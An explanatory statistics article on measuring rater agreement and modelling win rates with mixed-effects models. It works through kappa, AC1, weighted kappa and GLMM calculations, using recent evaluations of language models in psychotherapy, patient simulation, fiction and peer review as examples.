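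The clinicians compared the replies on seven criteria. Five were qualities of good therapy: active listening, empathy, building trust, respect for the patient's autonomy, and support for changes the patient wants to make. The other two were safety and overall preference. On each criterion, they picked a reply or marked "both equally good/bad".

The researchers counted a win for a model on each post where more clinicians chose its reply than the other model's. The trained model won more posts than the original on all seven criteria, with smaller margins on safety and overall preference. On overall preference, the reported figures work out to 64 wins, 27 losses and nine ties.

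The clinicians agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, despite the score of 64 to 27. Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.048 for overall preference and 0.184 for safety.

### Calculating kappa

Jacob Cohen devised kappa in 1960 for two raters, and Joseph Fleiss published a version for larger panels in 1971. Both allow for the fact that raters sometimes agree by luck. Two people who toss coins give the same verdict half the time, so 50% agreement on a choice between two answers is no evidence of shared judgment. Kappa is the agreement above chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

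kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose three raters compare systems X and Y on ten questions. All three choose X on four questions, and all three choose Y on another four. On the last two questions the raters split 2–1, once for X and once for Y.

1. Find the agreement on each question, which is the share of rater pairs who voted alike. Three raters make three pairs. On a unanimous question all three pairs agree, which gives 1. On a 2–1 split one pair agrees, which gives 1/3.
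2. Average over the questions: (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.867. This is the observed agreement.
3. Find each system's share of all the votes. X has 12 + 2 + 1 = 15 of 30, so each system has half.
4. Square the shares and add them up: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. This is the chance agreement, the probability that two votes drawn at random from the whole pile match.
5. Put the two into the formula: (0.867 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.73.

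Step 1 has a shortcut for larger panels. If n raters vote on a question, with n₁ choosing the first category, n₂ the second and so on, their agreement is [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]. A tie counts as its own category. If three of six clinicians prefer the trained model, two prefer the original and one votes for a tie, the agreement on that post is (6 + 2 + 0) / 30, or about 27%.

Suppose 50% of the clinicians' votes went to the trained model, 30% to the original and 20% to ties. Two clinicians would then agree by chance on 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of posts. A kappa of 0.048 would mean that they agreed on 41%, and a kappa of 0.184 would mean 49%.

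The same invented shares help explain how a panel with almost no agreement can produce a score of 64 to 27. Suppose six clinicians vote independently, and each has a 50% chance of preferring the trained model on any post, a 30% chance of preferring the original and a 20% chance of calling a tie. Their kappa would be about zero, yet the trained model would win about 63 posts in 100, lose 21 and tie on 16, which is close to the real result. Its lead would be 20 points counted by votes but 42 points counted by posts, because taking the majority of six votes on each post magnifies a modest preference.

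### Words for numbers

In 1977, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch attached words to ranges of kappa, and researchers still use them:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

The psychotherapy clinicians' agreement was slight on both criteria by Landis and Koch's cut-offs. Landis and Koch did not derive these cut-offs from data and themselves called them arbitrary.

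Researchers also apply the verbal labels for kappa loosely. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) had four model judges decide whether replies to medical questions dealt properly with missing information. Their kappa was 0.65, which Afrasyab calls "only moderate" in the abstract and "substantial" in the results. Two independent clinicians who rated 50 of the same replies reached a kappa of 0.47. The 95% interval, from resampling the prompts, was 0.24 to 0.68, so the data are compatible with fair, moderate or substantial agreement.

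Even a precisely measured kappa is hard to label as weak or strong agreement, because it depends on how the votes divide between the categories as well as on how often the raters agree.

### When most votes go one way

The same three raters now judge ten new questions. All three choose X on eight questions, and two of the three choose X on the other two. The observed agreement is again 0.867. But X now has 28 of the 30 votes, so chance agreement is (28/30)² + (2/30)² = 0.876, and kappa is (0.867 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) = −0.07.

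Kappa is slightly below chance level even though the raters almost always preferred X. This is the prevalence problem, which Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990. The calculation is correct, because any two people who each picked X 93% of the time without reading anything would also agree on about 87% of questions. Only the two votes for Y could show that the raters were responding to particular questions, and those votes fell on different questions, so no two raters agreed on Y.

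Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, used the prevalence problem to explain a kappa of −0.06. They had built an AI system that diagnoses patients by asking them questions, and they needed simulated patients to test it. An existing simulator described symptoms too precisely, so they made a vaguer version. Three board-certified physicians compared the two simulators in 41 scenarios. The conversation in each scenario was the same up to the patient's last reply, and the physicians chose the reply more typical of real patients or marked the two as comparable. The new simulator won 46.3% of scenarios and the old one won 24.4%.

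One physician, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 of the 41 scenarios as comparable, mostly cases outside gastroenterology. Won and colleagues argue that the other votes were so heavily in favour of the new simulator that kappa fell to about zero despite "substantial raw agreement".

Their own figures don't support this. The three pairs of physicians gave the same verdict in 34%, 42% and 29% of scenarios, or 35% on average, and people who choose at random among three options agree 33% of the time. The votes weren't very lopsided either, since the new simulator received only about half of them. The reported kappa implies a chance agreement of about 39%, which is higher than the physicians' actual agreement. The near-zero kappa here means that the physicians agreed no more often than expected by chance.

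The researchers then looked only at the 19 scenarios in which the gastroenterologist had a preference. Average agreement rose to 58%, and they concluded that the disagreement reflected limited confidence outside one's specialty rather than real conflict. But dropping the 22 scenarios that the gastroenterologist called comparable was almost bound to raise agreement, because one colleague gave the same verdict in only one of them and the other in none. These two colleagues agreed with each other about as often in the 19 selected scenarios (42%) as in the other 22 (41%).

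The ballot added to the problem because physicians had to vote "comparable" both when they thought the replies equally realistic and when they couldn't judge them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving physicians a separate "abstain" option for answers outside their expertise.

### Gwet's AC1

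The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different measure, AC1, in 2008. It has the same formula as kappa but a different chance agreement. Gwet assumed that raters guess only on the items they find hard, and that when they guess they pick every category equally often. If nearly all votes fall into one category, there can't have been much guessing, so chance agreement should be low. The formula is:

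chance agreement for AC1 = (1 − sum of squared vote shares) / (number of categories − 1)

In the lopsided example, chance agreement under AC1 is (1 − 0.876) / 1 = 0.124, so AC1 is (0.867 − 0.124) / (1 − 0.124) = 0.85. In the first example, where X and Y each got half the votes, chance agreement is 0.5 under both methods, so AC1 and kappa are both 0.73.

AC1 is most useful for rare events, where a few judgments can change kappa sharply. Won and colleagues had three annotators check 265 of the simulator's replies for contradictions with the patient's record, and they found contradictions in only two (0.75%). If all three annotators had flagged both replies, kappa would be 1. If only two of the three had flagged each reply, just two of the 795 judgments would be different, but kappa would fall to 0.50, while AC1 would stay above 0.99.

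The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when raters ignore the items. Three raters who picked X 93% of the time without reading the answers would have an AC1 of about 0.86. In the check for contradictions, the annotators' AC1 was 0.98, but annotators who each flagged 0.75% of replies at random would also score 0.98, so the figure is not evidence that the real annotators could recognise a contradiction.

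The psychotherapy study is a real example of this objection. The researchers also tested a model judge, in which GPT-5 played 50 different patients and the majority view counted as its answer. On overall preference, the judge chose the trained model on every post where the clinicians had a majority. It agreed with the clinicians on the 64 posts that the trained model won and disagreed on the 27 that it lost, an accuracy of 70.3%. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the clinicians was zero, as it always is when one of two raters always gives the same answer. AC1, by the formula above, is 0.60.

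The researchers treat the kappa of zero as a side effect of lopsided votes and prefer AC1. They also note that the judge's 70.3% accuracy is better than the 65.5% that individual clinicians achieved against the majority of their colleagues. But always picking the trained model would also score 70.3%. If the aim is to find out whether the judge can predict which replies clinicians will prefer, zero is the right result. The high accuracy shows only that the judge and the clinicians favour the same model overall.

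Afrasyab reports a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50 for the two clinicians, and attributes part of the modest kappa to prevalence. The effect of prevalence is small, because about 61% of the clinicians' labels fell on one side, which is too even a split for the choice of measure to matter much. Both figures are low mostly because the clinicians gave opposite labels to 13 of the 50 replies.

### Coding votes by position or by system

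The two ten-question examples can describe the same votes. In the lopsided one, X wins eight questions unanimously and two by 2–1. If X's answer was on the left of the screen for four of the unanimous questions and one of the split ones, and on the right for the rest, counting votes by side gives four 3–0 wins for the left-hand answer, four 3–0 wins for the right-hand answer, and one 2–1 win for each. These are the counts in the first example, with "left" and "right" in place of X and Y.

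The same 30 votes give a kappa of −0.07 when coded by system and 0.73 when coded by screen position, which Landis and Koch would label "poor" and "substantial". The raters agree equally often under both codings, but chance agreement is 0.876 when votes are coded by system and 0.5 when they are coded by position. X appears on the left in half of the comparisons, which spreads its votes evenly over both sides and makes the vote shares equal.

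Coding by position measures whether raters pick the same text for any reason, including that one system is usually better, while coding by system measures whether raters agree on which questions X does well or badly on, beyond its overall lead. When a paper reports only "Fleiss' kappa", readers often can't tell which coding it used.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports Krippendorff's alpha for seven readers who chose between pairs of short stories, with the votes coded by position and also by model. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing votes and can count some disagreements as worse than others. When every rater votes on every item and all disagreements count the same, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

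Averaged over six criteria, alpha was 0.070 by position and 0.048 by model. The difference was larger for how strongly a story provoked emotion, where alpha was 0.082 by position and −0.006 by model. On that criterion, readers gave about 65% of their votes to the models trained to reason. Two votes drawn at random with those shares would match 54.5% of the time, and the readers agreed 54.1% of the time. Their slight agreement by position therefore came entirely from a shared preference for the models trained to reason.

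Coding by position works only if every rater sees a given pair in the same order, as these readers did. If the software shuffles the order for each rater, two people who prefer the same answer will often click on opposite sides, and their votes will be counted as disagreement. The analyst can fix this by converting every vote to the system it favoured, then picking one system at random for each question to call "first".

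### Near misses on a five-point scale

On the five-point scale that Feng and colleagues used, physicians who saw the same pair of answers in the same display mode agreed between 74.1% and 76.9% of the time, depending on the criterion. However, the researchers counted any two votes within one point of each other as agreement. A vote of "about equal" therefore counts as agreeing with both "A somewhat better" and "B somewhat better".

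Chance agreement is high under this definition. If two raters each choose one of the five points at random, there are 25 equally likely combinations. The raters choose the same point in five of them and adjacent points in eight, so they agree 52% of the time (13/25).

Real votes cluster in the middle of the scale, which raises chance agreement further. In Real-POCQi, roughly 40% of accuracy votes were "about equal". If the full distribution were 8%, 20%, 44%, 20% and 8%, two votes drawn at random would be within one point of each other 70% of the time, so agreement of 74% to 77% would be only slightly better than chance.

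A fairer summary for an ordered scale is weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968. It gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the version that Feng and colleagues used, the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the distance, so a two-point gap costs four times as much as a one-point gap and a four-point gap costs 16 times as much. It can be written as:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

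For the distribution above, the squared gap between two votes would average 2.08 by chance. A weighted kappa of 0.30 would mean that the physicians' squared gap averaged 1.46. The square roots of these averages give a typical gap of 1.2 points between physicians' votes, compared with 1.4 points between random votes.

The study's weighted kappas were between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on verifiability. The researchers call the first four "moderate to high", but they are only fair on Landis and Koch's scale. The agreement rate on verifiability was still at least 74.1%. Because the rate barely changed when weighted kappa fell from around 0.3 to 0.09, it is not very informative about agreement.

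These figures are all imprecise because few physicians judged the same pair in the same mode. The study's averages suggest there were about 100 pairs of votes to compare, so an agreement rate of 75% has a standard error of around four percentage points.

Physicians can agree much better than this on other tasks. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians mark language models' answers to 200 German exam-style questions as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer in view. The average Cohen's kappa between two physicians was 0.61. The same physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and Krippendorff's alpha for those ratings, with squared distances, was only 0.21. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide. Physicians largely agree on whether an answer matches a reference but agree much less on matters of degree, and choosing between two acceptable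 answers is usually a matter of degree.

### What a low kappa means for a win rate

A low kappa does not make a win rate wrong or uncertain. In the short-story study, readers judged the story by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 more emotionally provoking 61.4% of the time, with an interval from 51.2% to 71.6%, although Krippendorff's alpha for those votes was 0.035.

Low agreement can make a win rate more precise, because it means less clustering within questions. If n raters vote on each question, the variance of the win rate is about [1 + (n − 1) × kappa] times what it would be for independent votes, where kappa is calculated from votes coded by system. The table applies this to 600 votes, from six raters on each of 100 questions, and a win rate near 50%. The first two rows use the kappas from the psychotherapy study, and the third uses the kappa of 0.73 from the first worked example.

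| Kappa | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent number of independent votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 1.24 | 480 | 2.3 points |
| 0.184 | 1.92 | 310 | 2.8 points |
| 0.73 | 4.65 | 130 | 4.4 points |

These standard errors account only for chance in which questions were sampled. They are approximate for the psychotherapy study because it allowed ties.

Low agreement is a bigger problem for claims about individual questions. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of n votes is: n × kappa / (1 + (n − 1) × kappa). For six clinicians it gives 0.58 on safety and 0.23 on overall preference. If another six clinicians judged the same 100 posts, the two panels' average votes on overall preference for each post would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.23. The trained model would probably win again by a similar margin, but on a rather different set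 of posts. This makes it risky to study the 27 posts it lost to find out what went wrong. It is also risky to test a model judge by treating the majority verdict on each post as the correct answer, because many of the judge's apparent errors will be due to noise in the clinicians' votes.

Kappa also doesn't show whether raters are unsure or firmly disagree. For example, two panels of ten raters could each judge 100 questions, with X winning 70% of the votes in both. In the first panel, every rater prefers X on about 70% of the questions, more or less at random. In the second, seven raters always choose X and three always choose Y. Kappa is about 0 in the first panel and −0.11 in the second, so a reader wouldn't find either value unusual.

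The first panel's win rate is much more reliable than the second's. Ten new raters like those in the first panel would again give X about 70% of their votes, with a standard error of 1.4 points. In the second panel, the win rate depends entirely on how many raters of each kind the researchers happened to recruit, and the standard error is 14.5 points. Researchers need to look at X's win rate with each rater to tell which kind of panel they have.

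## Seven readers, 60 story pairs and the mixed-effects model

A binomial generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) estimates how much raters differ in which system they prefer, which kappa does not show. It also estimates how much questions differ, and the interval around the win rate accounts for both sources of variation.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* illustrates the method well because it applies both a mixed-effects model and two bootstraps to the same votes. The raters were undergraduates from the English and psychology departments of one university, and they knew short stories well. Their taste in fiction is no guide to what clinicians want from a medical answer, but the same statistics apply to both.

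### The stories and the readers

The researchers collected 20 story premises, 15 from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and five from Reedsy, a site for writers. For each premise they generated pairs of stories of about 500 words, one by a model trained to reason at length and one by a model without that training. There were three matchups of 20 pairs each:

- GPT-5 (auto), which decides for itself how long to reason, against GPT-4o
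- GPT-5 (high), with its reasoning effort set to high, against GPT-4o
- DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3

The DeepSeek matchup is the better test of reasoning because its two models share a base model. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed.

The researchers chose seven readers from 70 student applicants and paid them $100 each. The readers did not know which model wrote which story. For each of the 60 pairs, every reader had to choose one story on each of five criteria (authenticity, emotion provocation, empathy, engagement and narrative complexity) and an overall favourite, which gave 7 × 60 × 6 = 2,520 votes.

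The fastest reader spent a median of 108 seconds on a pair, which means reading nearly 600 words a minute even if voting took no time. The researchers kept this reader, an English major who reads professionally, and found that excluding the reader's votes changed the win rates by at most 1.9 points.

Agreement was very low:

| Criterion | Fleiss' kappa | How often two readers chose the same story |
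|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.035 | 52.5% |
| Emotion provocation | 0.080 | 54.1% |
| Empathy | 0.184 | 59.2% |
| Engagement | 0.059 | 53.3% |
| Narrative complexity | 0.016 | 52.1% |
| Overall preference | 0.035 | 51.9% |
| Average | 0.068 | 53.9% |

The researchers think this reflects real differences in taste, not careless reading. The gap between individual readers supports that view. They chose the reasoning model's story 36.7% to 80% of the time, and chance alone would rarely move a reader's 60 votes more than 13 percentage points from the average of 55%. The researchers cite the three pairs in which all seven readers chose the same overall favourite, but this is weaker evidence, because seven people voting independently at the study's win rates would be unanimous on about two pairs in 60 by chance.

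### From a coin flip to a mixed-effects model

GPT-5 (auto) won 84 of its 140 overall-preference votes against GPT-4o, or 60%. The simplest test compares the votes with tosses of a fair coin, which would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 2% of the time. By this test, the readers preferred GPT-5.

The mixed-effects model starts from the same coin, but with an unknown bias:

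logit P(win) = b0

The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A 60% chance of winning means odds of 1.5 to 1, so its logit is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 1 to about 73%, 2 to about 88%, and −1 to about 27%.

The log-odds scale is useful because the next step is to add reader and story-pair effects, and adding percentages can give impossible results. If GPT-5 wins 60% of votes on average, a reader 25 points keener on it than average and a story pair 25 points more favourable to it would bring the total to 110%. Any sum of log-odds converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

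The full model gives every story pair and every reader a shift of its own:

logit P(reader a prefers the reasoning model's story in pair i) = b0 + uᵢ + vₐ

- **b0** is the log-odds that a typical reader picks the reasoning model's story in a typical pair.
- **uᵢ** is the question effect, here the effect of story pair i. It is positive when the reasoning model's story is unusually good compared with its rival. The model treats the 20 values as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown variance.
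- **vₐ** is the rater effect. It is positive when reader a leans towards the reasoning model more than other readers do, and it has a normal distribution and variance of its own.

If b0 is 0.4, a reader with an effect of +0.7 who judges a pair with an effect of −0.5 has log-odds of 0.6, or a 65% chance of choosing the reasoning model's story. The two effects are called random intercepts because each one raises or lowers the baseline log-odds.

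The reader and pair effects are crossed, meaning that every reader judged every pair. This lets the model separate them. A reader who picks GPT-5 on pairs where the other six split evenly tends to prefer GPT-5, while a pair on which all seven pick GPT-5 probably has a better GPT-5 story. If each rater had brought different questions and voted once on each, the model could not separate the question effects from the noise in single votes.

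The null hypothesis is b0 = 0, meaning that a typical reader has no preference on a typical pair. This is weaker than the coin-flip test's hypothesis that every vote is a fair toss, because it allows some readers to love GPT-5's stories and others to hate them, as long as the two groups balance out.

### How the software fits it

If we knew the 20 pair effects and seven reader effects, we could calculate the probability of the observed votes by multiplying 140 probabilities together. We don't know them, so the software has to average over every value they could take, giving more weight to values that the normal distributions make likely. This average is an integral in 27 dimensions. It has no exact formula, and because the effects are crossed, it doesn't split into a small integral for each reader.

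The researchers used the Laplace approximation in the R package lme4. It finds the peak of the function inside the integral, replaces the function with a bell-shaped hill that has the same height and curvature at the peak, and uses the hill's volume, which has a formula. The software repeats this for different values of b0 and the two variances until it finds those that make the votes most probable.

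Here is the first step for a single invented reader, who chose GPT-5's story in 16 of 20 pairs. Suppose b0 is 0.44, the variance between readers is 0.49, and the pairs do not differ. The reader's raw rate of 80% is 0.95 above b0 in log-odds. The peak, however, is at v = 0.60, where the two sides of this equation are equal:

16 − 20p = v / 0.49

The left side is the number of wins minus the number the model expects, and it pulls the effect upwards. The right side pulls it back towards zero, because large effects are unlikely under the normal distribution. At v = 0.60, p is 74% and both sides equal 1.22. The model therefore estimates this reader's true rate at about 74%, below the observed 80%, because a rate based on only 20 votes can easily be off by chance.

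The Laplace approximation evaluates the function around only one point. *A comparison of methods for the analysis of binomial proportion data* (Ferrari and Comelli, 2016) describes a slower alternative, adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which uses several points and is more accurate in small samples. lme4 offers it only for models with a single random effect, so a model with random effects for both raters and questions has to use Laplace.

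The researchers used the profile likelihood to compute a 95% interval for b0. For each value of b0, the software re-estimates both variances and records how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum. The interval contains every value for which the fall is less than 1.92. Converting its two ends from log-odds to probabilities gives an interval for the win rate. If that interval includes 50%, the data are compatible with b0 = 0.

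### What happens to 84 wins out of 140

Three analyses of the same 140 votes give quite different impressions:

| Analysis | What it allows to vary | Result for GPT-5 (auto) |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval, a standard formula for independent votes | Single votes | 52% to 68% |
| Pair bootstrap | Story pairs | 99.9% of resamples above 50% |
| Binomial GLMM | Story pairs and readers | 43% to 78% |

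The GLMM's interval is twice as wide as the Wilson interval because the readers differed so much. The estimated variance between readers is 0.49, a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds, and the estimated variance between pairs is zero. With b0 at about 0.44, roughly two-thirds of readers would choose GPT-5's story between 44% and 76% of the time.

A rough hand calculation shows the effect on the interval. The noise in 140 votes contributes 1 / (140 × 0.24) = 0.030 to the variance of b0, and the seven readers contribute 0.49 / 7 = 0.070. Together they give a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.17 from the noise alone. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.44 and converting back gives 46% to 74%. The profile interval is a little wider because the variance between readers is itself uncertain. When the software fixes b0 at a value far from the estimate, the readers look more spread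 out around that value, so the estimated variance rises and the value fits the votes better than it would if the variance stayed fixed.

The pair bootstrap makes GPT-5's lead look almost certain, even more certain than if the votes were independent, in which case about 99% of resamples would put GPT-5 above 50%. Every resample contains the same seven readers, so the bootstrap doesn't count the differences between them as uncertainty. Those differences even make the result look steadier. If four readers always chose GPT-5 and three always chose GPT-4o, every pair would split 4–3, and GPT-5 would win 57% of the votes in every resample.

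### The 18 win rates

Three matchups and six judgments make 18 win rates. The GLMM, like the bootstrap that resamples readers, finds a significant preference in five of them, against ten for the pair bootstrap. These are the ten:

| Matchup and criterion | Win rate | GLMM interval | Variance between pairs | Variance between readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (auto), emotion provocation | 70.7% | 58.4 to 83.3 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
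| GPT-5 (auto), empathy | 68.6% | 56.2 to 84.1 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 (high), empathy | 69.3% | 57.7 to 84.4 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 (high), engagement | 65.0% | 50.1 to 80.7 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1, emotion provocation | 61.4% | 51.2 to 71.6 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 (auto), engagement | 58.6% | 47.2 to 70.2 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 (auto), overall preference | 60.0% | 43.4 to 77.5 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
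| GPT-5 (high), emotion provocation | 62.9% | 46.2 to 79.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 (high), overall preference | 62.9% | 45.7 to 80.8 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1, engagement | 39.3% | 22.0 to 54.9 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The first five rows are significant under the GLMM and the last five are not. DeepSeek-R1's 61.4% of votes on emotion provocation is significant but GPT-5 (auto)'s 60.0% on overall preference is not, because readers hardly differed in how they judged emotion in the DeepSeek stories but differed a lot in their overall preferences on the GPT-5 stories.

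Readers add more uncertainty to the win rates than story pairs do, because readers usually vary more and there are fewer of them. The variance between readers is larger than the variance between pairs in 12 of the 18 fits, with medians of 0.38 and 0.28. Dividing each median by the number of readers or pairs gives 0.38 / 7 = 0.054 for readers and 0.28 / 20 = 0.014 for pairs, so readers contribute about four times as much uncertainty to a typical win rate. A bootstrap that resamples pairs instead of readers therefore misses most of the uncertainty.

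The five significant results also need some caution, because the researchers did not adjust for running 18 tests. The tests share the same seven readers, so an unusual panel could produce several false positives at once. The result for GPT-5 (high) on engagement is the least secure, since its interval starts at 50.1%.

These intervals are wide, but they still show a problem with model judges. The researchers had language models score each story on the five criteria and counted the story with the higher average as the overall winner. This judge preferred the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs. Its win rate was above the GLMM interval in 17 of the 18 cases. On overall preference, DeepSeek-R1's win rate was 95% with the judge and 42.9% with the readers (27.4 to 57.5). Seven different students from the same departments would probably not have closed that gap.

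### Zero variance between questions and near-zero kappa

In six of the 18 fits, the software estimated the variance between pairs as exactly zero, which is called a singular fit. This happens when results differ from pair to pair by no more than chance would produce. The best-fitting variance would then be zero or negative, but a variance can't be negative, so the estimate stops at zero.

Kappa and the variance between pairs measure much the same thing. If some pairs strongly favour one model and others strongly favour its rival, readers will tend to agree with one another on each pair, and both numbers will be high. The share of the total variance that comes from pairs is:

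variance between pairs / (variance between pairs + variance between readers + 3.29)

The 3.29 (π²/3) is the variance of the random noise in a single vote on the log-odds scale. With the median variances, the share is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.38 + 3.29) = 0.07, about the same as the average kappa in the agreement table. For GPT-5 (high) on empathy, where the pairs differed most, the share is 0.22. That matchup and criterion also had the highest agreement in the study (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29).

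Alpha and the variance between pairs can appear to conflict when researchers code agreement by screen position, because that coding counts a shared preference for one model as agreement. On emotion provocation, alpha by position for GPT-5 (auto) against GPT-4o was 0.147, one of the higher values in the study, yet the variance between pairs was zero. The mixed-effects model captured the readers' general preference for GPT-5 in the intercept b0, which left nothing for the pair effects to explain.

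An estimated variance of zero is weak evidence that all the pairs were equally balanced, because seven votes on each of 20 pairs are too few to distinguish a small variance from none. The interval from a singular fit includes no uncertainty about which premises the researchers chose, so it is somewhat too narrow. One remedy is a Bayesian fit with a prior that keeps the variance away from zero, though the result then depends partly on the prior.

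### Seven readers are very few

The model uses seven readers to estimate how much readers vary in general, and estimates from such small samples tend to be too low. For normally distributed data from seven readers, a nominal 95% profile interval for this variation would contain the true value only about 92% of the time.

Ferrari and Comelli measured this kind of problem by simulating experiments in which 16, 24 or 32 subjects each made up to 30 yes-or-no choices, and then testing for effects that did not exist. A good test would give false positives 5% of the time. With 16 subjects, the GLMM fitted by Laplace approximation gave them 6% to 13% of the time, depending on how many choices each subject made and how much the subjects differed. In some scenarios with few subjects, the software often failed to find a solution. An ordinary linear regression on each subject's number of successes gave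 false positives 4% to 7% of the time, but was less likely to detect real effects.

These simulations compared groups of subjects and used a cruder test than the profile likelihood, so the percentages don't apply directly to the story votes. But seven readers is less than half of their smallest sample. Seven is also too few to check whether reader effects follow a normal distribution. If students mostly fall into two groups, one that likes GPT-5's short sentences and one that strongly dislikes them, the normal distribution is the wrong assumption, and the data would hardly show it.

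### Fixed or random

Treating story pairs and readers as random draws is a choice that determines which claims the analysis can support. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) traces the case for treating questions this way to a 1973 psychology paper by Herbert Clark on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose an experiment finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. If the analysis treats those 40 words as the only words of interest, the difference can look certain even though another 40 words might reverse it, and adding participants doesn't solve this. To draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, a researcher has to treat the words as a sample.

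Długosz and colleagues apply this to a well-known result about language models. Researchers had taken 100 school maths problems from a benchmark, written 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and found that 25 models did worse on the variants. They concluded that the models did not really reason. The new study re-tested 20 of the models with this GLMM, which gives each of the 100 original problems a random intercept:

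logit P(correct) = b0 + b1 × (1 if the question is a variant, 0 if it is an original) + problem effect

Only eight of the 20 models changed significantly. The 5,000 variants came from only 100 underlying problems, so they carried much less information than their number suggested. Because some fits did not converge, the researchers also resampled whole problems 2,000 times and refitted the mixed-effects model each time. They based their conclusions on this bootstrap. Their earlier single fits had found significant changes in two more models.

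The same argument applies to raters. The pair bootstrap in the story study treats the seven readers as fixed, so it tests whether these seven people would prefer GPT-5's stories on new premises. They almost certainly would. The GLMM tests whether other readers would too, and the data aren't enough to tell. Both questions are reasonable, and a hospital choosing a tool for its own four cardiologists may care only about those four.

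In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied an AI tool that warns clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi about possible errors. They had good reason to include a fixed effect for each clinic, because the study covered all of Penda's clinics in the county and there were no others to generalise to.

The mixed-effects model treats the readers and story pairs as random samples, but neither was chosen at random. The researchers ranked the Reddit prompts by popularity, filtered them by hand and picked the most promising applicants as readers, so the results generalise at best to similar prompts and similar students. They also kept only one story per model for each premise in a matchup, so a pair effect combines the effect of the premise with chance variation in the stories the two models produced. The same 20 premises recur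 in all three matchups, so the 60 pairs cover only 20 different requests.

### The typical rater and the average rater

The b0 in the model is the log-odds that a typical rater, one whose effect is zero, chooses the system on a typical question. The win rate it implies differs from the average over all raters. Suppose b0 is 1 and two readers have effects of +2 and −2. Their log-odds are 3 and −1, so they choose the system 95% and 27% of the time, which averages 61%. A reader with an effect of zero would choose it 73% of the time. Averaging over different raters and questions pulls the win rate towards 50%.

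In the story study, GPT-5 (high) won 69.3% of the votes on empathy, where the pairs differed more than anywhere else. The software couldn't compute a profile interval, so the researchers used a Wald interval, which is symmetric around b0 in log-odds. It runs from 57.7% to 84.4%, so b0 is about 1.0, or 73%. The paper's table therefore shows the average win rate next to an interval for the typical reader and pair. The gap between the average and typical win rates is smaller in most rows, and it doesn't affect the test, because a typical win rate of 50% also means an average of 50%. But b0 would be misleading if quoted as the share of votes a system can expect to win.

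Generalised estimating equations (GEE) estimate the average outcome directly. The analyst specifies how that average depends on the predictors and guesses how strongly outcomes in the same cluster are correlated. The standard errors are calculated from the observed variation between clusters, so they are roughly right even if the guess is wrong, provided there are many clusters.

Korom and colleagues used GEE on nearly 40,000 patient visits, of which a panel of physicians checked a random sample for errors. Each physician rated one visit at a time, so this was not a side-by-side comparison. They grouped visits by the treating clinician, because the same clinician tends to make the same kinds of mistake. The 106 clinicians were enough for the method to work well. Before adjustment, clinicians with the AI tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 31.8% fewer history-taking errors. In the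 model, which also adjusted for the clinic and patients' characteristics, the reductions were 16.8% and 25.3%.

Standard GEE allows for only one kind of cluster. The Penda analysis did not group the ratings by physician, though each of the 108 physicians rated about 65 visits on average. This probably does little harm, because a strict physician who doesn't know which visits involved the tool will be strict about both kinds. Ignoring the rater would be a bigger problem in a side-by-side comparison, because raters also differ in which system they prefer. Grouping the story votes by reader would give a win rate of 60% for GPT-5 (auto) and essentially the same standard error as the bootstrap that resamples readers. With only seven clusters, that standard error would tend to be too small.

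### A Bayesian version with 45 scientists

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, fitted a Bayesian binomial GLMM to judgments by experts. They asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence. The model for correctness is:

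logit P(criticism is correct) = b0 + reviewer effect + paper effect

Each AI model has a fixed effect, as does the human reviewer whom the scientists rated lowest. These effects are measured relative to the human reviewer they rated highest, whose level is b0. The paper effects are random. The coefficient for GPT-5.2 is −0.64, which means that on a typical paper its criticisms have about a 90% probability of being correct, compared with about 95% for the highest-rated human reviewer.

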